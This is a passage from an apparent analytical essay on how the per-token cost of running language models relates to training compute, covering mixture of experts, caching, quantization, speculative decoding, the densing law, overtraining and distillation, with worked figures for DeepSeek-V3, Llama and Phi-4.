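DeepSeek-V3 has 11x fewer active parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but each active parameter costs about 9x as much to use, so its tokens are only 1.2x cheaper, though they arrive almost twice as fast. A provider that accepts slower replies can save much more. DeepSeek achieved 1,850 output tokens per second per chip, which comes to $0.30 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour.

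Training compute also depends on active parameters, so a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed for training too. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on the 15 trillion tokens usually given for Llama 3, it used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11 times as much. DeepSeek reports that V3 is the stronger model. The architecture can't explain the whole difference, because the two companies also used different data and training methods.

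DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Some readers found this implausibly low. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that V3 follows the known scaling laws.

This comparison supports the fourth premise, that savings in inference compute indicate savings in training compute. Inference and training compute fell by the same factor because active parameters fell while the number of training tokens stayed about the same. But Erdil's modelled costs fell by 1.2x, so an analyst who relied on them would greatly underestimate the saving in training compute.

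### Smaller caches

Attention runs several calculations in parallel, called heads, which can pick out different relationships between tokens. In the original design, each head has its own keys and values, and the chip has to store them all in a cache. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. If each set is shared by eight heads, the cache is an eighth of the size.

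Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, compresses the keys and values. For each token, the model stores a short list of numbers from which it can recover what each head needs. DeepSeek's V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers for each key and each value, so without compression it would have to store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. It stores only 576, or 57x fewer. For a text of 100,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, this reduces the memory needed from 400 gigabytes to 7.

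The usual estimates are lower. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives a reduction of up to 93.3%, or 15x, and *FengHuang* gives up to 10x. The figure depends heavily on the design used for comparison, and against grouped-query attention with eight heads to a group, V3's memory saving would be about 7x. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to model architectures, says latent attention is harder to build and serve but preserves more of the model's quality for the same memory saving.

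Both methods mainly help inference. During training, the model processes all the tokens of a text at once, so it doesn't reread a cache for each new token. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists latent attention among the ideas that made long texts practical, separately from improvements in training efficiency.

Latent attention lowers the cost of a token while increasing the number of operations needed to generate it. The third premise, that cost corrected for hardware follows inference compute, therefore fails here. According to Erdil, V3's version needs about four times as much attention arithmetic per token as the usual design. DeepSeek accepts this because the chips would otherwise sit idle while waiting for memory. With ordinary attention and long texts, a chip uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity, and groups of 12 heads raise this only to about 4%.

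### Lower precision

Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory a model occupies and the time needed to read it, and doubles the speed of arithmetic on an H100. In Erdil's model, storing Llama 3 70B's parameters in 8 bits lowers the cost from $0.70 to $0.37 per million tokens, and 4 bits lowers it to $0.23. Replies also speed up from 83 to 122 tokens a second.

Rounding the parameters can make the model worse, and customers may not know that a host has done it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a study that compared 31 hosted Llama models with Meta's originals and found that 11 gave detectably different output. The test couldn't show whether lower precision was the reason.

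Lower precision can also make training cheaper, but this is harder because training consists of many small adjustments, and rounding errors can build up. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's heavy arithmetic but kept the master copy of the parameters in 32 bits. The chips kept too few digits when adding up long series of 8-bit products, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise storage at regular intervals. The 8-bit arithmetic saved chip-hours but did not reduce training compute as counted in FLOP.

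### Speculative decoding and better batching

In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting them gives every possible output the same probability as if the large model had generated it alone. At the first rejected token, the large model supplies a replacement and the small model continues from there.

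If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, and the small model makes γ guesses at a time, the average number of tokens from each pass is:

tokens per pass = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, which Erdil considers typical, each pass of the large model produces just under three tokens. The provider therefore reads the large model's parameters about once every three tokens instead of once per token. Erdil estimates that, at a fixed cost per token, speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. But the large model checks four guesses to produce about three tokens, so it does about a third more arithmetic per token, on top of the small model's work.

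Fuller batches lower the cost of a token without changing the model. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment with medical models in which increasing the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. If the cost had consisted only of reading parameters, it would have fallen by a factor of 6.

Neither method makes a model cheaper to create. Batching also depends on demand. A service with ten times as many customers can keep its batches full for more of the day, so part of the fall in costs since 2023 may come from the growth of the market. That saving comes from neither better hardware nor algorithmic progress, and the corrections for markups and chip prices don't remove it.

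### The densing law

The techniques so far lower the cost of running a model of a given size. The other way to save is to get the same performance from a smaller model. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated how fast this has happened. They defined a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12 divided by 4, or 3.

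To find the effective number of parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They used these to estimate how prediction error on the test answers falls as models grow, and used larger existing models to relate prediction error to benchmark scores. They could then work backward from a model's score to a prediction error, and from that error to a number of parameters.

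They applied this to 29 open-weight base models (models that haven't had the extra training that turns them into chatbots) on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 95 days. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 14 each year.

A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Scientific American, citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. That is a 142-fold reduction, or about 12-fold a year. The two results aren't fully independent, because MMLU is also one of the five benchmarks in the densing law.

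Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase in density largely to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The method calculates effective parameters for a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it for longer. Because longer training takes more compute, the densing law is a poor guide to the cost of creating models, although it is evidence about the cost of running them.

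The trend also follows only the densest models, so it exaggerates progress in the same way as a series of record-low prices. Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers include exercises resembling the benchmarks in their training data, which would inflate density. The reference models are much smaller than most of the models under study, so the method relies on extrapolation. The reference models were also trained on data from MiniCPM-3-4B, which is itself among the densest models in the study.

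Xiao and colleagues also compared density with API prices. The price of matching GPT-3.5 halved about every 2.6 months, a 24-fold drop per year, which was faster than density rose. They attribute the difference to better serving software but did not correct for markups.

### Facts still need parameters

Li argues that the densing law applies to skills but not to facts. A better training method may help a small model reason as well as a large one, but no method lets a model work out what year an obscure museum opened. The model has to store that fact, and earlier research suggests that a parameter can store only about 2 to 4 bits of such information.

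To test this, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Among open-weight models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones scored hardly any better than older ones of the same size. The number of parameters needed for a given score fell by about 1.3x a year (95% interval 0.9x to 1.8x), whereas the densing law would predict about 11x a year at the doubling time Li used.

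Li's method of choosing questions may favour this result. Li used six models of increasing size to grade the difficulty of the questions, and dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one didn't. This removes ambiguous questions but also strengthens the relationship between size and score. However, the filter is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.3x and 11x, because the gap is so large.

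A cheap model that matches GPT-4 in mathematics may have much less factual knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 matches GPT-4o on many benchmarks, but DeepSeek reports that it scores lower on English factual questions. A mixture of experts partly solves this problem. Li found that factual knowledge depends more on a model's total parameters than on its active ones, so a developer can add experts to store more facts without adding much arithmetic per token.

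### Inferring a hidden model's size

Analysts have tried to infer the undisclosed sizes of closed models from price and speed. The best-known attempt is *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024).

When Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil calculated how fast and cheaply a provider could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips. A version about an eighth of GPT-4's size was consistent with GPT-4o's speed and price, allowing for some markup. Assuming GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion, but warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

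The estimate of GPT-4o's size depends on the assumed markup. If OpenAI charged twice what it cost to generate GPT-4o's output, that cost was $5 per million tokens. If it charged six times the cost, the cost was $1.67, and the model could be about a third of the size. An analyst can't work out both the markup and the size from the price alone. It is circular to assume a markup, use it to calculate that GPT-4o is small, and then explain the low price by the small size.

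Erdil's estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has around 400 billion parameters relied partly on the assumption that Anthropic charged a significant markup. That assumption matters because Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served about 60 tokens a second, and Erdil thought a very well-optimised system might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without making a loss. Anthropic's revenue barely covered its serving costs in the first half of 2025. Although this is a slightly later period, it suggests that the markup was smaller than Erdil assumed and that Sonnet may be larger than estimated.

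Speed is less circular evidence of a model's size than price, because it doesn't depend on the markup. In the 2025 paper, Erdil found that the top speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its size. By that rule, GPT-4o's speed would imply that it is about 3 to 7 times smaller than GPT-4 Turbo. But speculative decoding may double a model's speed, and the rule would then wrongly imply that the model had shrunk to a quarter of its size.

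The best evidence that GPT-4-level models shrank comes from models of known size. By the end of 2024, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, had better overall benchmark scores than the original GPT-4. This comparison doesn't require any assumption about prices, but it does require knowing GPT-4's size.

### The size of GPT-4

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size. It was the company's first model without a published parameter count, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is unconfirmed. Erdil's 2025 paper relies on a July 2023 article by Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong, which describes GPT-4's architecture as a mixture of experts. If that description is right, the model's active parameters would number well below 1.8 trillion. The active count matters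 more than the total for training compute and for the arithmetic per token.

Li's factual questions provide a check on model size that doesn't use prices. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, and open-weight models with that score have about 0.6 trillion parameters. The 90% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2 trillion, so 1.8 trillion is possible but near the top. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which corresponds to about 0.4 trillion. On these central estimates, GPT-4o is only 1.6x smaller than GPT-4, compared with the 8x or 9x that Erdil inferred. However, the intervals are too wide to rule out a much larger difference.

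The blended price fell 78x between the launches of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Changes to the model itself account for an estimated 4x of this, if GPT-4's reported architecture is accurate. Erdil (2025) estimates that GPT-4 costs $4.53 per million tokens to run, compared with $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 on the same chips. Some of that difference comes from storing V3's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16.

The comparison is rough, because Erdil's costs are for generating output and the V3 setting is almost twice as fast as the GPT-4 one. DeepSeek's own system generated tokens for much less than $1.10. Still, the gap between 4x and 78x is large, which leaves much to be explained by markups, newer chips and better serving.

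### Have frontier models grown again?

In December 2024, Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. Some causes of the shrinkage could happen only once, such as the discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data. Reasoning models had made fast generation more valuable, which favours small models, but cheaper hardware would eventually favour larger ones. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

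Li's estimates suggest that OpenAI's largest models have grown. The table gives total parameters. The figures in the first two rows come from applying Li's calibration to the models' scores, and the others are Li's own.

| Model | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 trillion | 0.2–2.0 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 trillion | 0.1–1.2 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
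| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

Li interprets the estimate for GPT-5.5 as a real increase in size. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is also large, at about 3.5 trillion parameters. Estimates above 1 trillion are especially uncertain because only two open-weight models that large were available for calibration. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It estimates only 0.2 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, far fewer than for its predecessors, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

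The analyst firm Omdia found much slower growth. Parameter counts of frontier models have risen only about 5% a year since 2021, or less than 30% in five years, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI Model Growth Slows as Small Models Scale Up* (2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so Omdia's figure can hold only if its series started above 1.2 trillion in 2021, several times GPT-3's 175 billion. The two findings may differ mainly in their starting points.

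A large increase in total parameters doesn't have to make tokens much more expensive. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses about a fifth as many for each token. Li's estimates show that the newest models probably store more, but they don't show how much more computation those models need per token, because the method can't detect active parameters.

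## Overtraining and distillation: cheaper to run, not cheaper to train

Many of the record-low prices for GPT-4-level output are for small models, which need little compute per token. In the simplest case, a small model also takes less compute to train, although the two savings differ in size. But a developer can also make a small model perform like a large one by training it for longer or on a larger model's output, which lowers inference compute but may raise training compute. The fourth premise, that savings in inference compute show savings in training compute, may therefore fail for these models.

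### The square-root relation

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can spend it on a large model and few tokens, or on a small model and many. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reanalysed the data and put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model with this ratio compute-optimal. For such a model, the rule for training compute becomes:

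Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of training compute. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so inference compute per token grows at the same rate. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found roughly this pattern among real language models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token.

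Suppose better methods allow a compute-optimal model with 20 billion parameters to match an older one with 60 billion. The older model was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and the newer one on 400 billion. Inference compute per token falls 3x, but training compute falls 9x, because the newer model has a third of the parameters and trains on a third of the data. If inference compute fell 3x a year in this way, a forecaster who used the same rate for training would underestimate the training gains by a factor of 27 after three years.

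On this reasoning, the 3.2x a year that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices would correspond to about 10x a year in training, with an interval from about 2x to 46x. Some researchers nevertheless combine the two kinds of rate without converting them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could accelerate AI research by itself, and the relevant quantity in that model is inference efficiency. Because the price-based estimate is so uncertain, Tadepalli averages it with three estimates from training, including one of 2.7x a year for language models. Under the square-root relation, a training rate of 2.7x would imply only 1.6x in inference, so the 2.7x and 3.2x estimates are further apart than they look.

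The 9x also depends on what the new methods save. The table shows three cases, each with the model resized to minimise training compute.

| What the same score now requires | Inference compute per token | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the parameters and a third of the tokens | 3x lower | 9x lower |
| A third of the parameters, the same tokens | 3x lower | 3x lower |
| The same parameters, a third of the tokens | Unchanged | 3x lower |

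A mixture of experts fits the middle row if we count only active parameters. Better data may fit the bottom row, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that higher-quality data lowers the optimal number of training tokens per parameter. Such progress makes models cheaper to train but not to run, so it would not show up in a price series.

### Shrinking a model at a fixed loss

All three cases assume that developers choose the model size that minimises training compute. To see what happens when they choose a smaller one, we need a formula for how well a model of any size performs. Hoffmann and colleagues measured performance by the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers often name the formula after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues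 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The next term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last is the extra loss from limited data.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own values for the five constants were wrong, because their fitting program stopped too early and their paper rounded the results. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the paper and obtained:

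loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

The table starts from Chinchilla and shows what it takes to reach the same loss, 1.974, with half or a quarter of the parameters.

| | Chinchilla | Half the size | A quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 35 billion | 17.5 billion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.1037 | 0.1320 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0530 | 0.0247 |
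| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 29 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 104 | 1,680 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Compared with Chinchilla | 1x | 1.3x | 5.2x |
| Inference compute per token (FLOP) | 140 billion | 70 billion | 35 billion |

Halving the model's parameters raises the loss from limited size by 0.022, so more data has to lower the last term by the same amount. That takes 2.6x as many tokens, which with half the parameters means 1.3x the training compute. Researchers call this overtraining, which means using more data than would minimise training compute so that the model is cheaper to run.

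The quarter-size model uses a quarter of the computation per token without any algorithmic progress, since DeepMind could have trained it in 2022 with the same methods and enough data. An analyst who saw the fourfold reduction and applied the square-root relation would conclude that training compute had fallen 16x. Training compute would actually have risen 5.2x, so the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 84.

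Overtraining also has a limit. A model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters would be too small to match Chinchilla's loss, even with infinite data, so overtraining can reduce inference compute by at most about 6.5x. If developers went from no overtraining to the maximum over two years, the price of a token would fall by at most 2.6x a year as a result, and that decline would then stop. Overtraining can therefore strongly affect a short price series, but it can't explain a decline that lasts a decade.

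### How reliable are these multiples?

The multiples depend heavily on the constants. For *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, a much wider range than Hoffmann and colleagues had covered. The table repeats the calculation with three sets of constants.

| Source of the constants | Training compute at half size | Training compute at a quarter of the size |
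|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit | 0.92x | 1.2x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.3x | 5.2x |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 2.2x | 16x |

Under the original constants, a half-size Chinchilla would be cheaper to train than Chinchilla itself. Those constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The constants from Sardana and colleagues also have weaknesses. They come from much smaller models, and the paper gives the exponents to only two decimal places.

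Their experiments still suggest that 5.2x may be too low. Models kept improving even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts. If so, a developer would need more than 29 trillion tokens to train the quarter-size model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, even when fitted by an improved method, becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to more compute.

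Equal loss also doesn't fully guarantee equal ability. Sardana and colleagues found that loss closely tracked average scores across many benchmarks, but Li's test of obscure facts suggests that a small model will still store less factual knowledge than a large one.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

Overtraining is one of several ways to use more compute in training and less in inference. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that it could cut inference compute by up to about 5x in exchange for 16x more training compute. They used the original Chinchilla constants, but the corrected ones give a similar result, with a fivefold cut from Chinchilla taking about 20x more training compute. They also give an example in which a tenfold cut takes 100x more training compute, but that is impossible under the corrected formula.

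Pruning also uses extra training compute to reduce inference compute. A developer trains a model, removes the parameters closest to zero, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. Removing a fifth of the parameters in each round until a tenth remain takes about 4.5x the original training compute. In the largest image-recognition models that Villalobos and Atkinson examined, pruning reduced inference compute by about 10x for a 5x increase in training. They suspect that this favourable rate is peculiar to those models, which were too large for their data. They also doubt that pruning would add much to overtraining, since both work by reducing the number of parameters.

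Across the techniques, they expected that developers could make inference at least 10x cheaper for most tasks by spending 10x to 100x more on training. They also estimated that 10x to 100x more inference compute could make up for about 10x less training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares this second estimate with data on reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, one model used 111,300 tokens, while a model with a tenth of its training compute used 1.6 million. That is 14x as many tokens, within the predicted range. The increase in compute was probably smaller, because a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and needs less arithmetic per token.

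Because developers can trade training compute for inference compute at these rates, two models with the same score can have very different ratios of the two. We can therefore infer little about the cost of creating a model from the price of running it, unless we know which trade-off its developer chose.

### Why heavy use justifies overtraining

Because training is a one-time cost, the best model size depends on how many tokens customers will use. Sardana and colleagues formalised this by minimising the total over the model's lifetime, at a fixed loss:

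Total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

If nobody uses the model, the second term is zero and the compute-optimal ratio is best. The more tokens a developer expects to serve, the more it makes sense to train a smaller model for longer. For a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, they calculate that an overtrained 7-billion-parameter model would use 17% less compute in total. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens served, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which uses 28% less compute. These examples use Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, so they probably overstate the savings from overtraining.

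With the corrected constants, overtraining still saves compute overall for a popular service. The half-size Chinchilla takes an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train but saves 70 billion FLOP on every token, so the savings offset the extra training after 2.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's service handled about 430 billion tokens, excluding cached input, on the day for which it published its costs. At that rate, the half-size model would offset its extra training in six days. The quarter-size model would use less total compute than the half-size one after 66 trillion tokens, or about five months.

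Counting operations understates the incentive to overtrain, because an operation usually costs more in inference than in training. In a model of dollar costs, Sardana and colleagues assume that chips use 50% of their arithmetic capacity in training but only 1% when generating text. To serve 2 trillion tokens, Chinchilla would need 1.3% more computation than the alternative that needs the least, but it would cost 36% more than the cheapest alternative. A provider that can fill large batches would use more than 1% of its chips' capacity, so the cost difference would be smaller.

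Growth in demand can therefore lower the price per token even without new discoveries. A company that expects ten times as many customers for its next model has a reason to make that model smaller and train it for longer, which raises training compute but lowers the price per token.

### Llama 3 8B

Meta's small Llama models show how far developers have taken overtraining. According to Sardana and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 7B on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. Training compute rose 17x from the first model to the third, while computation per token stayed about the same because model size hardly changed.

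Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the compute-optimal ratio. Training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% more than for Chinchilla, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have 33 billion parameters and take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Meta therefore used about 5.5 times as much training compute as that larger model would need, and got a model that takes about a quarter as much compute to run.

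This estimate extrapolates the formula well beyond the data it was fitted to, and it leaves out improvements in data quality and training methods since 2022. Sardana and colleagues note that it is hard to separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of better tokens across the three Llama generations. They think the Chinchilla formula would overstate the effect of token count, which would leave a larger role for real improvements in method.

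The next version of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, set the record low price for matching GPT-4 on HumanEval. Its price of $0.10 per million tokens reflects its small size, and would not have been higher if Meta had used ten times as much compute to train it.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation is another way to improve a small model. In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that came next in the text, such as "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". In distillation, a larger model called the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and the smaller student learns to reproduce these probabilities. The teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana", so the student also learns how plausible the wrong answers are. Researchers disagree about why this works so well, as Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025)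 note in *Distillation Scaling Laws*.

The teacher can also generate text, called synthetic data, which the student then trains on in the ordinary way. This training doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can buy the text through an API.

Microsoft's Phi-4, which set the record low price for matching GPT-4 on both GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, depends heavily on synthetic data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says the model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic data made up 40% of those tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. Each of the two collections contained about 290 billion unique tokens, and the model was trained on the synthetic one almost 14 times over.

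Abdin and colleagues argue that text generated by a language model can be easier to learn from than human writing. A person writing up a mathematics problem may start with the answer, which a model training on the text has no way to predict yet. A language model writes its solution one token at a time, so each step follows from the text before it. In tests with smaller models, training on the synthetic data 12 times gave better MMLU scores than training on it 4 times and using new web pages for the rest of the training.

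Synthetic data passed on skills much better than facts. Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o, which the report calls its teacher, on science and mathematics, scoring 56% against 51% on GPQA and 80% against 75% on MATH. But it scored 3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where GPT-4o scored 39%. In a separate experiment, a model trained entirely on synthetic data scored 15 points lower than the previous Phi model on a trivia test and 12 points higher in programming.

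Contamination seems unlikely to explain the mathematics result. Abdin and colleagues also tested the finished model on American school competitions held in November 2024, after they had collected all the training data, and it outscored much larger models.

### Charging for the teacher

Training Phi-4 took about 6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This leaves out the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o and the compute used to write the synthetic data. Busbridge and colleagues give a formula for the whole bill when the teacher supplies probabilities, which for short texts is approximately:

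Total compute = 6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. An analyst can include or exclude each teacher term. For synthetic data, the term for running the teacher depends on the number of tokens the teacher generates, because the student can train on them repeatedly without another run of the teacher.

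OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's size or training data, so the next table uses a hypothetical teacher with 200 billion parameters, Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, and a compute-optimal 4 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating 580 billion tokens for Phi-4 takes another 2.3 × 10²³.

| What the student is charged for | Total (FLOP) | Compared with training the teacher |
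|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 8.4 × 10²³ | 5.7x less |
| Plus writing the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5x less |
| Plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1x less |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.2x more |

The student needs 14x less inference compute per token in every row. Under the square-root relation, this would imply a 200x fall in training compute, far more than the fall under even the most favourable accounting.

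Generating the data probably cost more than the table assumes. Abdin and colleagues had models draft and revise many of the texts, and answer the same question several times to check for agreement, so the models generated many tokens that the student was never trained on.

Counting all of the teacher's training toward the student always makes the student's total higher than the teacher's, however good the method is. That total is right when a developer trains a teacher solely to produce one student, but not for GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to sell to millions of customers and would have trained without Phi-4. Dividing the teacher's training among several students, or between students and customers, is more reasonable, but no natural rule sets the shares, so the one-tenth share used in the table is arbitrary.

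### When distillation saves compute

The accounting would matter less if distillation saved compute even after including the compute used for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss, then used it to find the best way to allocate a given amount of compute.

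When total compute included the teacher's training, ordinary training always produced a better model of the same size. Distillation could do better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training caught up, because a model with enough data can learn everything its size allows directly from the text.

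Running the teacher takes a lot of compute. For each token, training the student takes six operations per parameter, and running the teacher takes two. A teacher three times the size of the student therefore doubles the compute per training token, so distillation saves compute only if it reaches the target with fewer than half the tokens. A developer can reduce this overhead by storing the teacher's predictions and reusing them for several students.

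Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher model helped the student up to a point and then made it worse, because the student could no longer imitate the teacher's predictions well. This limits how directly a developer can convert a very expensive model into a very cheap one.

They also calculated how a developer should divide total compute among training the teacher, running the teacher and training the student. With 10²⁵ FLOP or more, roughly half should go to training the student if it has fewer than about 3 billion parameters, and most of the rest to running the teacher. For a student above 10 billion parameters, the best division was about a third for each. An analyst who counted only the student's training would therefore miss half to two-thirds of the compute.

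These results apply to a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities and is judged by its loss on ordinary web text. Phi-4 learned largely from text written for training, and its strengths are in reasoning. A teacher that writes clear solutions to hard problems may give the student training text that is rare on the web. Distillation might therefore save more compute on mathematics benchmarks than these experiments suggest, though there is no comparable formula for estimating how much more.

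### Is better distillation algorithmic progress?

Some researchers would object to treating distillation as a distortion in the price data, since learning to distil well is itself an advance in method. Gundlach and colleagues include distillation in their definition of algorithmic progress, along with better training data and mixtures of experts. If a company learns to distil a better model from the same teacher, customers pay less for the same answer, and the saving doesn't come from cheaper chips or smaller margins.

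The Phi models support this view. Phi-4 has the same number of parameters as the largest Phi-3 model and nearly the same architecture, but it scored 56% on GPQA, up from 31%, and 80% on MATH, up from 45%. Abdin and colleagues credit better data, a better order and mixture of training material, and new methods in the later stages of training. But some of the gain may come from a better teacher, since the earlier Phi models learned largely from GPT-4 and Phi-4 learned from GPT-4o.

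The objection is right about inference efficiency. A student that performs a task with 14x less computation per token is more efficient to run, no matter who paid to train its teacher. Overtraining also makes a model more efficient to run, but it requires no new knowledge, because the developer only chooses a different point on a known tradeoff between model size and training compute. Better distillation improves that tradeoff by producing a better student at the same size and training compute.

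Distillation has a narrower effect on training efficiency. Better distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability another model already has, but it does much less for a developer trying to reach a new capability, who has no stronger teacher to learn from. Phi-4 outscores its teacher, GPT-4o, in science and mathematics, which shows that a student can somewhat surpass its teacher in particular subjects. But the 14-billion-parameter model answers 3% of factual questions correctly, so it is far from a general replacement for GPT-4o.

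Price series are especially sensitive to distillation. A series that tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score begins when GPT-4 goes on sale, so the developer of every cheaper model in it could have trained on output from GPT-4 or a later, stronger model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that greater use of distillation may be one reason prices fell faster at high benchmark scores than at low ones. If so, some of the fastest price declines measure how quickly developers can copy a capability into a smaller model after another company has paid to create it.

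## Price falls compared with falls in training compute

The fourth premise is that savings in inference compute show savings in training compute. Several developers have published enough about their models for us to test this. We need the prices and training compute of models that match GPT-4 on one benchmark.

### Five models that reach GPT-4's score

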